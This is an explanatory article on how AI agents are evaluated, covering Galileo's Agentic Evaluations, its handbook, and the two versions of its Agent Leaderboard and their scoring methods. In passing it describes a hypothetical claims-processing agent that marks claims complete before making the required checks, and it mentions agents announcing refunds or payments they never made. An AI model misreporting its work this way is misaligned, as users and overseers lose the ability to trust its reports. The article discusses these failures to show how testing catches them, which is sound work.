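# Vikram Chatterji on Evaluating AI Agents and Galileo's Agent Leaderboard

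## Why Chatterji says multi-step agents need different tests

Vikram Chatterji co-founded Galileo, which sold software for testing and monitoring AI systems, and led it until the networking company Cisco bought it in 2026. In 2025 he argued publicly that AI agents, which carry out a task over several steps, need different tests from chatbots, which only reply. Galileo based a product, a free handbook and the Agent Leaderboard on this argument. The leaderboard is a public ranking of language models, the text-trained programs that run both chatbots and agents.

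Before Galileo, Chatterji led product management at Google AI for a decade, according to *Vikram Chatterji's Blog Posts*, his author page at Splunk, Cisco's software subsidiary. His team there built early language-model applications for retail, finance, healthcare and call centers. He started Galileo in early 2021 with Atindriyo Sanyal, who had worked on Siri at Apple and on Uber's machine-learning platform. The Neon Show, a podcast that interviewed Sanyal, lists Reddit, Airbnb, Comcast and Procter & Gamble among the company's customers. Galileo's software recorded what customers' AI applications did, scored the recordings with automatic graders and could block a bad output before a user saw it.

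Futurum Group's *Cisco To Acquire Galileo* dates Cisco's announcement of the purchase to April 9, 2026. Cisco did not disclose the price, according to CRN's *Cisco To Snap Up AI Observability Startup Galileo Technologies*. In the announcement, Cisco said it aimed to add Galileo's tools to Splunk, its line of software for monitoring computer systems. The deal has since closed, and Splunk now sells the product as Splunk Agent Observability. VentureBeat had named Cisco as a Galileo customer in January 2025.

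### One conversation with a banking agent

An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out a task by choosing and taking actions, usually over several steps. Bennett (2025), in *Taming Rogue AI Agents with Observability-Driven Evaluation*, a conference talk for Galileo, showed a small one in a bank's chat window. A user asks for an account balance, and the agent replies that it has no access to account information. The user then asks for the balance of the checking account, and the agent asks what the account is called. When the user answers "checking account", the agent finally looks up the balance and reports it.

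The lookup is a tool call, a structured request by the model to run an outside function. The request includes the function's name (here, one that gets a balance) and its arguments (here, the account). The trace records each step the agent took in one run. For the last turn, it contains a call to the language model, the decision to use the tool, the data that came back, and a second call to the model to turn the data into a sentence. An LLM judge is another language model, prompted to grade the first one's output. Bennett used judges to check whether the agent had completed the user's request in each turn and whether it had at least made progress toward it.

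| Agent's turn | Completed the request? | Moved toward it? |
|---|---|---|
| Denies having access | No | No |
| Asks for the account's name | No | Yes |
| Looks up and reports the balance | Yes | Yes |

Bennett asked his audience whether the agent had worked. Some raised their hands for yes and more for no, and he said both groups were right because the user got the balance but needed three turns to do so. A test of only the last message would have passed the run. The traces showed that the agent had a tool for fetching balances but sometimes failed to use it, which was a problem a developer could act on. Bennett proposed adding an instruction to the agent's prompt, but the demonstration ended before anyone tried it.

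### The argument

Chatterji starts from a change in how companies use language models. He told VentureBeat in January 2025 that some of Galileo's customers had started trying to adopt agents over the previous six to eight months. A model could now serve as a "smart router" that picks the API calls (requests to other programs for data or actions) needed to finish a task. In *Can Your AI Strategy Be Future Proof?*, a podcast interview recorded after OpenAI launched its web-browsing agent Operator, Chatterji said that programmers used to write out the whole sequence of steps in code. Now, he said, they state the result they want and let the model work out the steps.

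That freedom gives an agent more places to go wrong, and Chatterji listed them as questions. Did the model choose the right tool? Did it call the tool correctly, and what happened next? Did it plan the task properly? Did it complete the task, and what does "complete" mean? In December 2025, on Chain of Thought, a podcast that Galileo sponsors, he added to this list the servers through which agents reach their tools and the handoffs between agents.

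A developer cannot tell which step failed by checking only the final answer, because a pass or fail for the whole run is one bit of information, too little to identify one broken step among twelve. Chatterji comes close to saying this in the launch announcement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Galileo Provides Agentic Evaluations to Spur Developers to Build Reliable AI Agents*, where he said that the complexity of agents made it hard for developers to understand "where failures occur and why". His colleagues Lores and Khomusi (2025) were more explicit in *Introducing Agentic Evaluations*, where they wrote that the usual metrics grade a model's final response, while an agent does a good deal before it gets that far.

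Chatterji also said his customers want to see the steps an agent took even when its answer is correct, because it may have made unnecessary API calls. A check of the final answer would not catch those calls. The banking agent was also wasteful, but it tried the user's patience rather than adding to the computing bill.

Chatterji concludes that developers have to test the steps as well as the result. He said engineers came to Galileo asking what unit tests and regression tests now were for them. A unit test checks one small piece of a program against a known correct result. Developers rerun regression tests after every change to catch anything that has stopped working. His answer was "evals", by which he meant a set of test cases, a set of metrics, and a routine for finding out how the system fails, all rerun whenever the code changes.

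Chatterji compared an agent with a newly hired sales representative to show how such a test suite grows. A manager sets an expectation, say ten booked calls a week, and then checks how many people the recruit contacted, who they were, and what came of it. These checks reveal failures that nobody had predicted. If an agent does badly with only one type of customer, for example, the developer collects those cases into a data set and writes a metric for them. On his account, nobody can write the full list of tests before the agent runs, unlike with a function that adds two numbers.

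How much of this a company needs depends on how serious a mistake would be. Chatterji said one public mistake could ruin a bank's reputation, while a chatbot's mistake is less serious at a food-delivery company because the company isn't handling people's money. He recommended that both kinds of company start with one or two uses and release them to 1% of users, then 5%, then 10%.

### The product, and what depends on the judges

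Galileo released Agentic Evaluations, the product built on this argument, on January 23, 2025. Lores and Khomusi listed four metrics:

- Tool Selection Quality: did the model pick the correct tool and arguments?
- Tool Errors: did any individual tool fail?
- Action Advancement: does each trace show progress toward the goal?
- Action Completion: does the final action match the original instructions?

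LLM judges produced the scores, and the software also tracked cost and delay at each step. For the two tool metrics, Lores and Khomusi reported AUCs of 0.93 and 0.97 on "popular benchmark datasets" that they did not name. AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a grader gives a randomly chosen good example a higher score than a randomly chosen bad one. AUC measures ranking, so a grader with an AUC of 0.93 can be wrong more or less than 7% of the time, depending on the passing score its user sets. SiliconANGLE's *Galileo unleashes platform for evaluating AI agents* (2025) nonetheless called the metrics "between 93% and 97% accurate". The launch post gave no AUC for Action Advancement or Action Completion, the two metrics that cover more than a single tool call.

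Chatterji made his case to VentureBeat on the day Galileo released a product meant to solve the problem he described. He said companies were launching agents without good testing and suffering for it, but the article contains no example. Still, the argument for examining an agent's steps does not depend on Galileo. Chatterji himself called displaying traces "the easy part" and said anybody could build a tool to do it. He thought the grading was hard. Galileo had at first let developers write their own metrics, and they struggled. To score whether an agent had planned well, they had to write a complicated prompt for a judge, choose a model to run it and then tune both.

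So the commercial claim depends on the judges being good, which the argument does not establish. A listener interrupted Bennett's talk to ask why anyone should trust a second AI to check the first if the first is untrustworthy. Bennett answered that the judge should be a stronger model than the one it grades, which a company can afford if it grades only a sample (he imagined 10,000 traces out of a million a day), and that people should read the judge's explanations and correct them. Both precautions are sensible, but neither measures how often a particular judge is wrong about a particular agent.

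Step-by-step grading is also difficult because an agent can often reach the same goal by several sequences of actions, as Lores and Khomusi themselves noted. A developer cannot simply compare the trace with one correct script, and a judge may mark down an unusual but sound route. The outcome is easier to grade fairly. A buyer who only wants to know which of two agents finishes more tasks could reasonably ignore the steps. Chatterji's argument is strongest when somebody has to repair the agent afterwards.

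### How errors add up over many steps

The argument so far shows that agents need a different kind of test. Showing that this need grows with the length of the task requires one more premise, that errors accumulate. SiliconANGLE's report on the launch includes the remark that the risk of errors grows with the size and complexity of the workflow. Chatterji did not quantify that risk in either interview, so the calculation below, which completes the argument, is not his.

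If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and any single failure makes the whole run fail, then it completes an n-step task with probability p^n. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each step completes a 12-step task in about 28% of attempts (0.9^12 ≈ 0.28) and a 22-step task in about 10% (0.9^22 ≈ 0.10). To complete the 12-step task in 90% of attempts, it would have to be right about 99.1% of the time at each step.

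One objection is that agents can notice and fix their mistakes. For example, an agent that receives an error message can try the call again. In that case the steps are not independent, because a failure at one changes what the agent does at the next, and one failure no longer makes the whole run fail. Galileo's own handbook describes agents that revise the plan after each step, agents that review their own output, and automatic retries when a tool fails.

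A small change to the formula shows how much this matters. Let the agent catch and repair a fraction r of its errors before they do harm. Each step then comes out right with probability p + (1 − p)r. With p still at 0.9:

| Share of errors repaired | Effective success per step | 12 steps | 22 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 28% | 10% |
| Half | 0.95 | 54% | 32% |
| Four fifths | 0.98 | 78% | 64% |
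| Nine tenths | 0.99 | 89% | 80% |

An agent that repairs 90% of its errors finishes the 22-step task eight times as often as one that repairs none, even if both are equally accurate on their first attempt at each step. Using p^n to forecast a real agent's success rate means assuming that it repairs none of its errors, as in the top row.

Dependence between steps can also make results worse. If the banking agent picks the wrong account at the start, it can carry out every later step correctly and still deliver the wrong balance. Some agents try to recover and get stuck repeating the same action, a failure common enough that the handbook gives it its own heading. Real agents can therefore succeed more or less often than the formula predicts, and the only way to find a given agent's success rate is to measure it.

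The percentages are much less alarming when agents can fix their own mistakes, but this gives developers another reason to read traces. A run in which the agent made four mistakes and fixed them all can end with the same answer as a run with no mistakes, even though it took longer, cost more and may have come close to failing.

### The handbook

Galileo made the case at length in *Mastering AI Agents*, a free book written mainly by its employee Pratik Bhavsar and published at about the time of the product launch. The book sorts agents into types and compares three frameworks for building them (LangGraph, AutoGen and CrewAI) before turning to evaluation in its third chapter.

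Bhavsar divides agent metrics into four groups. System metrics cover speed and resource use. Task completion metrics cover how consistently the agent finishes its work without human help. Quality control metrics cover whether the output meets format and accuracy requirements, and tool interaction metrics cover whether the agent picks suitable tools and uses them properly. Most of the individual measures are simple counts and rates, such as failed calls to the model, steps per task, cost per completed task, and requests for human help, and many don't need an LLM judge.

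The last chapter sorts the ways agents fail into three groups. The development problems are vague task definitions and the difficulty of evaluation. The language model problems are models that are hard to steer or expensive to run, bad plans, bad reasoning, and tool calls that go wrong because the model passes incorrect arguments or misreads the results. The production problems are missing guardrails, growing workloads, crashes the agent cannot recover from, and endless loops. Bhavsar suggests remedies for each problem, most of them general ("break down tasks into smaller, manageable subtasks"), but doesn't estimate how often each problem occurs. A developer can therefore use the list as a checklist but not to decide what to fix first.

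Bhavsar is fairly frank about when not to build an agent, although the book comes from a company that profits when people build them. He advises against agents for simple or rare tasks, where ordinary software is cheaper, and for small firms that may never earn back the cost. He would leave complex legal analysis, difficult diagnoses and high-stakes decisions in unpredictable settings to experienced professionals, and he thinks agents fall short in counseling and creative writing. This advice fits poorly with other pages, such as an earlier table that recommends one type of agent for "high-stakes decisions" and gives medical assistants as an example.

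In the book's only experiment, Bhavsar walks the reader through building a finance research agent. Given a question such as whether to invest in Tesla, the agent writes a plan, searches the web to carry out the first step, and then decides whether to revise the plan or answer. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini does the planning. The larger GPT-4o grades each response three times for "context adherence", meaning how well the response keeps to the material the agent retrieved.

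Average adherence ranged from 0.501 to 0.855 across the test runs. The run that Galileo's dashboard ranked first scored 0.844, took 84 seconds and cost a quarter of a cent. Each run had only one to seven responses, so the differences between runs could easily be chance. One trace is a better example of how the method can be useful. It scored 33.33%, which is consistent with one favorable verdict out of three. According to the judge's explanation, the retrieved documents supported the agent's figures for late 2022 and 2023 but not many of those for earlier quarters. Bhavsar suggests two possible fixes, a wider search for old reports or a prompt that requires a source for every number, but does not report trying either. The score also doesn't show whether the early figures were wrong, since an agent can give a correct number without support or accurately copy a false one from a document.

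Bhavsar compares GPT-4o checking the smaller model's work to an expert overseeing a novice. But in his code, the component that reviews progress and writes the final answer also runs on GPT-4o, so the judge was grading its own model's text for that answer.

The fourth chapter applies the metrics to five organizations: a healthcare network that processes insurance claims, an accounting firm, an investment firm, and two software companies, one with a coding assistant and one with an agent that scores sales leads. At the healthcare network, the agent marks claims as complete before it has made all the required checks. The task completion rate reveals the problem, and a mandatory checklist fixes it. Galileo introduces these as "hypothetical case studies", but a few pages later they read like reports of real events. It describes the outcomes in phrases such as "faster claims processing" and gives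 no figures. The case studies illustrate how somebody might use the metrics, but they are not evidence that using them works.

Most of the real cases in the book are about the benefits of agents, not about testing. The first chapter, for example, reports that staff at the healthcare provider AtlantiCare spent 41% less time on documentation with an agent from Oracle. The second ends with three short accounts of products built on the frameworks it compares, including a travel planner from Waynabox. Only one case, in the first chapter, involves Galileo's software. Magid, a firm that advises media companies, used it to monitor AI-written news and gained "100% visibility over inputs and outputs". The figure refers to how much Magid could inspect, and the book gives no count of errors before and after it started using the software.

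*Platform*, a session page from a spring 2025 university course, lists the handbook as required reading on tools for building agents and assigns a team of students to review it.

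## How the first Agent Leaderboard scored tool calls

In February 2025, a few weeks after it released Agentic Evaluations, Galileo ranked 17 language models using one of the product's metrics, Tool Selection Quality (TSQ). It posted the ranking on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. Bhavsar and Bronsdon wrote in *Introducing Our Agent Leaderboard on Hugging Face* that they had built the leaderboard to answer the question "How do AI agents perform in real-world business scenarios?"

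### What counts as a correct choice

TSQ grades an agent one turn at a time. According to Galileo's product documentation page *Tool Selection Quality*, a turn fails if the agent calls a tool when the user has no unanswered request, when none of the available tools can help, or when the conversation already contains the needed information. When a call is needed, the turn succeeds only if the agent picks the correct tool and supplies every required argument with the right name and value.

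Suppose a bank's agent has one tool that gets an account's balance and another that lists its recent transactions, and both need the name of the account. The right move then varies a good deal with the conversation:

| User's request | What the agent already has | Right move |
|---|---|---|
| Balance of the checking account | Nothing further | Call the balance tool for "checking" |
| The same balance again | The figure, from one turn earlier | Repeat it and call nothing |
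| A higher credit limit | No tool that changes limits | Admit this and call nothing |
| "My balance" | Several accounts on file | Ask which one and call nothing |
| Balance and recent transactions for checking | Nothing further | Call both tools |

In three of the five cases the agent should not call a tool, so a model that calls one whenever it is available would fail all three. The fourth case is the least clear because Galileo's definition does not list missing information as a reason not to call a tool. Bhavsar and Bronsdon did intend TSQ to cover it, and they instructed every model on the leaderboard to ask the user for missing information. The judge still has to determine from the tool's description whether the agent lacked information it needed.

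In the last row, an agent can miss a needed call or make an unneeded one, errors that Bhavsar and Bronsdon describe in terms of recall and precision. Recall is the share of needed calls that the agent made, and precision is the share of its calls that were needed. An agent that gets the balance but misses the transactions has a recall of one half and perfect precision. If it makes both calls and also looks up the nearest branch, its recall is perfect and its precision is two thirds. Bhavsar and Bronsdon note that such errors differ in severity, but TSQ computes neither number. The judge gives one yes or no for the whole turn, so on a strict reading the missed request and the harmless extra lookup both score zero.

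A mistyped argument also gets the same score as a wrong tool. A developer has to read the judge's explanation or grade the parts of the call separately to tell which happened. LlamaIndex's *Tool Selection Benchmark with 2 LLMs (Gemini Flash and Pro)*, which reuses Galileo's data, checks the tool's name, the argument names and the argument values separately.

### How ChainPoll turns verdicts into a score

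Galileo produced the scores with ChainPoll, its method of asking an LLM judge the same question several times. Friel and Sanyal designed it in *ChainPoll* (2023) to detect hallucinations, meaning false or unsupported claims in a model's output. They prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to reason step by step and then answer whether a text contained any. They typically asked five times and used the fraction of "yes" answers as the score. They preferred yes-or-no verdicts because these worked better in their early experiments than asking the judge for a number.

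TSQ is the share of verdicts that say the agent chose its tools correctly, so higher is better. If four of five verdicts are positive, the turn scores 4/5 = 0.8. The score measures how often the judge approved the tool call, not how much of the call was right. An agent that called the right tool with one wrong value could score anything from 0 to 1, depending on how many verdicts caught the mistake. Repeating the judgment evens out random variation between verdicts, but it doesn't help if the judge misreads a tool's description the same way every time.

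In their paper, Friel and Sanyal reported an AUC of 0.781 for ChainPoll at spotting hallucinations, against 0.673 for the next best method and 0.5 for guessing. The leaderboard used a different judge, GPT-4o, for a different question, so those figures are weak evidence of its accuracy there. GPT-4o was also one of the 17 models in the ranking, so it graded its own tool calls. Bhavsar and Bronsdon wrote that they collected "multiple independent judgments" for each interaction but didn't give the number, and their sample code does not set one. In its current documentation for the metric, also titled *Tool Selection Quality*, Galileo has replaced the fraction with true or false.

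### Seventeen models and fourteen datasets

Galileo chose 12 proprietary and five open-source models and gave them all the same system prompt, the standing instructions given before the conversation. Each model was to answer the user's query with the given tools, reply with a fixed sentence if no tool was relevant, and ask the user for any missing information. It could call several tools if necessary. Galileo set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's word choices, to zero.

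Bhavsar and Bronsdon argued that using the same prompt for every model makes the scores reflect the models' abilities rather than anyone's skill at writing prompts. This does remove one source of unfairness. But models respond differently to the same wording, so the ranking might change under another prompt, and a company would normally adjust the prompt to the model it had chosen.

The test conversations came from four existing collections, which Galileo sampled and sorted into 14 datasets:

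| Source | Datasets | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 7 | Irrelevant tools, missing tools, missing arguments, long context, and single, multiple and mixed calls within a conversation |
| xLAM, from Salesforce | 5 | One call, a choice among tools, several tools at once, repeated use of one tool, missing tools |
| τ-bench, from the company Sierra | 1 | Long context |
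| ToolACE | 1 | A single call within a conversation |

GPT-4o graded the responses, and Galileo averaged the 14 dataset scores with equal weight, regardless of how many conversations each dataset held. Bhavsar and Bronsdon said this kept any single capability from dominating, but half of the final score came from BFCL, which they described as strongest in "academic domains like mathematics, entertainment, and education". τ-bench, which covers retail and airlines, supplied one fourteenth of the score. xLAM and ToolACE cover many fields, some presumably commercial, but the overall mixture is odd for a ranking meant to reflect business use.

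### The results, and what the average hid

Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash came first. These are six of the February 2025 results, with some of the category scores that Bhavsar and Bronsdon published:

| Model | Average TSQ | Selected category scores |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.938 | 0.98 on irrelevant tools, 0.95 on composite tasks |
| GPT-4o | 0.900 | 0.99 on multiple tools |
| o1 | 0.876 | 0.98 on long context |
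| GPT-4o-mini | 0.832 | 0.99 on parallel calls, 0.51 on long context |
| Mistral Small (January 2025) | 0.832 | 0.99 on tool selection, 0.92 on long context |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.801 | 0.92 on missing tools |

Price did not predict rank well. OpenAI's o1 scored lower than Gemini 2.0 Flash, though it cost a hundred times as much, at $15 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $60 per million output tokens.

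GPT-4o-mini and Mistral Small tied with an average of 0.832, but on long context one scored 0.51 and the other 0.92, so they were not equally good choices for an agent that has to follow a long customer conversation. A model that scored 1.0 on 13 datasets and 0.51 on the last would average (13 × 1.0 + 0.51) / 14 ≈ 0.965. That would have put it at the top of the table, even though its one weakness might make it useless for some jobs.

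Bhavsar and Bronsdon published category scores and advised developers to check those relevant to their task, so a careful reader could avoid this mistake. Splunk's *Evaluating AI Agents on Tool Calling and Planning* describes a more extreme case from ToolFailBench, a July 2026 benchmark of tool-use failures. Models with nearly identical overall scores failed in very different ways, and two open models of similar size were 89 percentage points apart on tasks that required no tool.

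### Why DeepSeek was missing

Galileo did not rank DeepSeek's V3 or R1, although they were among the most discussed models of early 2025. Bhavsar and Bronsdon said this was because the models had limited support for function calling, another name for tool calls. According to official discussions of both models, they said, the then-current releases did not support it. They did not want to build a workaround and then publish misleading scores.

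The explanation holds up for R1, because DeepSeek listed function calling as unsupported in its guide to the reasoning model. It is less clear-cut for V3. DeepSeek (2024) had announced function calling in July of that year for deepseek-chat, the API name it later used for V3. However, in a notice last edited on February 5, 2025, in the Chinese edition of its *Function Calling* guide, DeepSeek warned that the feature was unstable, could produce looped calls or empty replies, and would probably be fixed in the next version.

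So V3 could call tools, but unreliably. The note on the leaderboard, which eDiscovery Today quoted in its report on the launch, also gave "limited function support" as the reason for leaving V3 out. That is more accurate than the announcement's further statement that the model did not support the feature. Galileo had a fair reason to wait for the fix, but V3's absence from the ranking does not show how it would have scored, and a company considering it at the time would have learned something from a low score.

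### One step of a sequence

The most important instruction in the system prompt was to "just call the first tool" if a task needed several tools in sequence. The sample code in the announcement fits this. For each row of a dataset, the program gives the model the prompt, the conversation so far and the available tools, calls the model once, and stores the reply. It never runs the chosen tool or returns a result to the model. The instruction makes sense without tool results, because the arguments of a second call often depend on what the first one returned.

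The documentation for the first version in the code repository, Galileo's *Agent Leaderboard*, contains the same prompt and loop. Both listings are abridged (neither defines the variable that holds the tools), and the program that ran the experiment is in a separate notebook in the repository, so its details could differ. Even so, a model that followed this prompt would stop after the first call.

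Suppose a user asks the bank's agent to pay the electricity bill if the checking account has enough money. The agent has to get the balance, compare it with the bill, make the payment if there is enough money, and confirm. On the first leaderboard, a model that requested the balance correctly got a perfect score, even if it would then have misread the figure, paid the wrong company or announced a payment it never made.

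Even in the datasets labeled "multi-turn", the earlier turns in the published loop are already written, and the model supplies only the next one. This tests whether a model can find what it needs in a long history, which GPT-4o-mini often failed to do, but not how it copes with its own earlier mistakes.

The first leaderboard measured something close to p in the formula p^n, where p is an agent's chance of getting one step right and n is the number of steps. It did not measure r, the share of errors that an agent repairs, because no model saw the result of a wrong call. If the averages were true per-step success rates and no model repaired its errors, Gemini 2.0 Flash would finish a 12-step task 46% of the time and GPT-4o 28%, so a gap of less than four points on the leaderboard would become a gap of about 18 points. If GPT-4o were better at recovering from its errors, the order could reverse.

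Testing single steps is cheap, puts every model in exactly the same situations, and lets a developer trace a failure to one decision and examine it. But Chatterji had argued for testing the result as well as the steps, and the first leaderboard did not test the result.

In their original form, two of Galileo's sources tested more than the leaderboard did. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the paper on that benchmark, describes multi-step tests in which a model's earlier actions change the situation it faces later. Leading models did very well on single-turn calls, but memory, decisions in changing conditions and long tasks remained open challenges. τ-bench also tests whole tasks. *Gemini 2.0 Flash High (February 2025)*, a results page from Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reports that the model completed 28% of the benchmark's airline tasks. That figure and Galileo's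 0.938 come from different tasks and graders, so the gap between them does not measure how much the extra steps lower a model's score. The results do show that a model could lead Galileo's ranking and still fail most of the tasks in a customer-service test.

The models on the first leaderboard chose actions but did not take them, as an agent would. The ranking is useful evidence about which models of early 2025 picked tools well when making one decision from a prepared conversation, but it is weak evidence about "real-world business scenarios", where a customer judges the agent by whether the bill got paid. eDiscovery Today nevertheless used the leaderboard to name Gemini 2.0 Flash the best AI agent. On the front page of the *Agent Leaderboard* repository, Galileo now describes the first version more narrowly, as a leaderboard "for evaluating tool calling performance".

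## How the second version scored completed tasks

Five months after the first leaderboard, Galileo released a second one that scored whole conversations. In *Launching Agent Leaderboard v2*, posted July 17, Bhavsar (2025) described the problems with the first. Galileo had by then tested more than 30 models, and so many scored above 90% that the ranking no longer separated them well, a problem called saturation. The test conversations came from public collections that developers might have trained on, so a high score could partly reflect memorization. Most scenarios were simple, and their text was fixed in advance. Galileo had also mixed its sources, so a bank or an insurer could not see how a model did in its own field.

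Bhavsar said that leakage into training data might have happened but gave no evidence that it had. The fixed text was probably the worst of these faults, because no model had to deal with the result of its own tool call.

### The Klarna story

Bhavsar opened the post with Klarna, a Swedish payments company. He wrote that its decision to replace 700 customer-service representatives with AI had "backfired so much" that it was rehiring people, and he offered the new leaderboard as a way to catch such failures early. Klarna did change course, but the story is exaggerated.

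In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said the chatbot did the work of about 700 full-time agents. Klarna had needed an average of 3,000 such agents, who worked for outside suppliers, and now needed a little more than 2,000. He said Klarna's own employees faced no layoffs in the short term as a result. Some of the suppliers' staff may well have lost work, but Klarna did not dismiss 700 of its own representatives.

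*As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) reported that Siemiatkowski admitted focusing too much on cost had led to "lower quality". As of May 2025, the rehiring consisted of two freelance agents and a pilot scheme, and a spokesperson said Klarna was "very much still AI-first". By November, Klarna said the chatbot was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna also said customer satisfaction had not dropped. Forrester analyst Kate Leggett was unconvinced and called the company almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment".

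Two weeks after the launch post, Bhavsar (2025) went further in *Best LLMs for AI Agents in Banking*, writing that Klarna's customer satisfaction had "collapsed". He cited press reports, but Klarna's own figures contradict the claim. A good benchmark might have revealed the chatbot's trouble with complicated questions, which Leggett said it could not answer. But Siemiatkowski blamed the decision to give up quality for lower costs, and a benchmark would not have shown him how much to give up.

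### What Action Completion counts

The second version kept Tool Selection Quality (TSQ), which grades the choice of tools, and added Action Completion (AC), which grades whether the agent accomplished everything the user wanted. According to Galileo's documentation page *Action Completion*, the agent must answer every question completely and confirm every action it was asked to take. Its responses must also be accurate and agree with what the tools returned.

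AC is all-or-nothing in one respect and a fraction in another. As with TSQ, the score is the share of "yes" verdicts from an LLM judge, but each verdict should be "yes" only if the agent met every goal. With three verdicts on a customer who has six goals, it could work out like this:

| What the agent did | Verdicts | AC |
|---|---|---|
| Met all six goals | Yes, yes, yes | 1 |
| Met all six, but confirmed one vaguely | Yes, no, yes | 0.67 |
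| Met five and forgot one | No, no, no | 0 |

An agent that meets five goals out of six gets the same zero as one that meets none, provided the judge notices the omission, so an AC of 0.67 doesn't mean that the agent met four of the six. A model's average AC is close to its share of fully completed conversations if the verdicts on each conversation mostly agree. Galileo has since replaced this fractional score, too, with a true-or-false one.

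Other tests check completion without a judge. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how τ-bench, one of the sources for the first leaderboard, does this. A program compares the shop's or airline's database at the end of the conversation with the one correct final state, and searches the agent's replies for the required information. This catches an agent that announces a refund it never made. But somebody has to work out the correct final state for every task, and the method doesn't suit tasks with several acceptable outcomes. AC avoids this work and can grade conversations with real customers, but it relies on the judge.

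### Five hundred invented scenarios

Galileo built 100 scenarios for each of five industries: banking, healthcare, investment, telecom and insurance. Each industry has 20 tools, according to NeMo Agent Toolkit's *Galileo Agent Leaderboard v2 Evaluation*, a guide to running the dataset in NVIDIA's software for building agents.

Anthropic's Claude generated the tools, which are descriptions with no working program behind them. The account balance tool, for example, has a name, a sentence on what it does, two required arguments (account number and type) and a format for its answer. Claude also generated the customers, giving each a name, age, occupation, personality, tone and preferred level of detail. Galileo then combined tools and customers into scenarios with five to eight goals each. Some goals depend on others, some requests leave out details the agent needs, and sometimes the right tool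 doesn't exist.

Galileo's code documentation, *Agent Leaderboard v2* (2025), lists five categories of scenario:

- adaptive tool use, where the agent has to combine tools as requirements change
- scope management, where some requests are inappropriate or impossible
- empathetic resolution, where the customer is upset as well as stuck
- extreme scenario recovery, where the agent handles a crisis with incomplete information
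- adversarial input mitigation, where the user tries to manipulate the agent

The ready-made script generates only the first category, which is also the only one in the sample data folders. It is unclear how much the 500 published scenarios test the other four, and a bank would care a lot about the last one.

### A customer leaving for Europe

In Bhavsar's main example, a bank customer is leaving for Europe next Thursday. The published lists match her with Margaret Chen, a 58-year-old English teacher nearing retirement who writes formally and likes full explanations. She has lost her Platinum credit card. She also wants to verify her mortgage payment on the 15th, set up automatic payments for her utility bills, find a branch near her hotel in Paris, get the euro exchange rate and set up fraud alerts for the trip.

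The simulation then runs as follows:

1. The program gives the agent its instructions, the list of tools and the customer's first message.
2. The agent replies, calling one or more tools if it chooses to.
3. For each call, a language model playing the tools makes up a result in the declared format, such as a confirmation that the bank has blocked the card.
4. A language model playing the customer reads the conversation and answers, perhaps with the name of the hotel.
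5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the simulated customer writes "COMPLETE" or the conversation reaches 15 turns.
6. LLM judges score the finished record for TSQ and AC.

This is a much better test of an agent than the first leaderboard, because the agent sees what its calls returned and can correct mistakes. It also has to find out what the customer wants. Her list of goals includes getting a replacement card before she travels, but her first message doesn't mention this, so the agent must offer a card or wait for her to bring it up.

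In Bhavsar's outline of the program, the simulated customer receives the tools' results as well as the agent's replies. If the agent looks up the exchange rate and forgets to pass it on, a real customer will ask again, but the simulated one may already have the number and end the conversation. The judge then has to detect the omission.

### The July 2025 results

Galileo ranked 17 models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came first on AC with an average of 62%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on TSQ with 94% but scored only 38% on AC. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-source model, with 53% on AC and 90% on TSQ. No model led in every industry, and xAI's Grok 4 led in none. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, generally completed less than the others.

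A session cost $0.068 with GPT-4.1, $0.039 with Kimi K2 and $0.014 with GPT-4.1-mini. Dividing cost by AC gives roughly $0.11 per completed conversation for GPT-4.1 and $0.07 for Kimi K2. GPT-4.1-mini would beat GPT-4.1 on this measure even if its AC were only 13%, so the measure is of little use by itself. It omits the cost of having a person help the customers whose conversations failed, and a few minutes of that person's time costs far more than any of these sessions.

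The scores are for models from mid-2025. The successor to τ-bench also tests customer-service agents, and Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page now lists it as saturated.

### Choosing tools well and finishing little

Part of the gap between Gemini's 94% and 38% comes from what each score counts. TSQ grades tool choices one at a time, while a single unmet goal should bring a conversation's AC to zero. If a conversation has n goals, and the agent meets each independently with probability g, it meets all of them with probability g^n, the same formula as for the steps of a task. Reading AC as the share of fully completed conversations, one can work backwards to g:

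| Model | AC | g with 5 goals | g with 6 goals | g with 8 goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 91% | 92% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 53% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38% | 82% | 85% | 89% |

With six goals, a difference of about seven points per goal produces the 24-point gap between GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The table is only an illustration, because real goals are not independent (a customer who fails an identity check may get nothing done). It still suggests that a model scoring 38% would do better at a company whose customers mostly ask for one thing. Leggett said many of the questions Klarna's chatbot received were repetitive and fairly simple.

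The number of goals in each conversation explains only part of the gap between TSQ and AC. If each of six goals took one tool call, and wrong calls were the only cause of failure, a TSQ of 94% would give an AC of about 69% (0.94^6), and a TSQ of 90% would give about 53%. Kimi K2 had a TSQ of 90% and an AC of 53%, but the match is probably a coincidence, since some goals need several calls. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a TSQ of 94%, but its AC was 31 points below the calculated 69%. It finished fewer conversations than Kimi K2 despite choosing tools better.

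An agent can fail in several ways after choosing its tools correctly. It may misread a result, forget to confirm that the fraud alerts are on, run out of turns, or drop a goal altogether. Bhavsar wrote that Galileo computed TSQ by sending each tool call to a judge. Taken literally, that means a call the agent never made could not lower the score. An agent that handled five of the customer's requests perfectly but forgot the exchange rate would then have perfect TSQ and an AC of zero. The two averages don't show which of these failures held Gemini back, so a developer would have to read the traces to find out.

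The two scores may conflict in some scenarios. When no tool can do what the customer wants, TSQ rewards an agent for admitting it and calling no tools. But AC requires the agent to accomplish every goal, so a strict judge would fail the same answer. All models face this problem, so it would lower every model's AC score without explaining why one model trails another.

### For and against synthetic data

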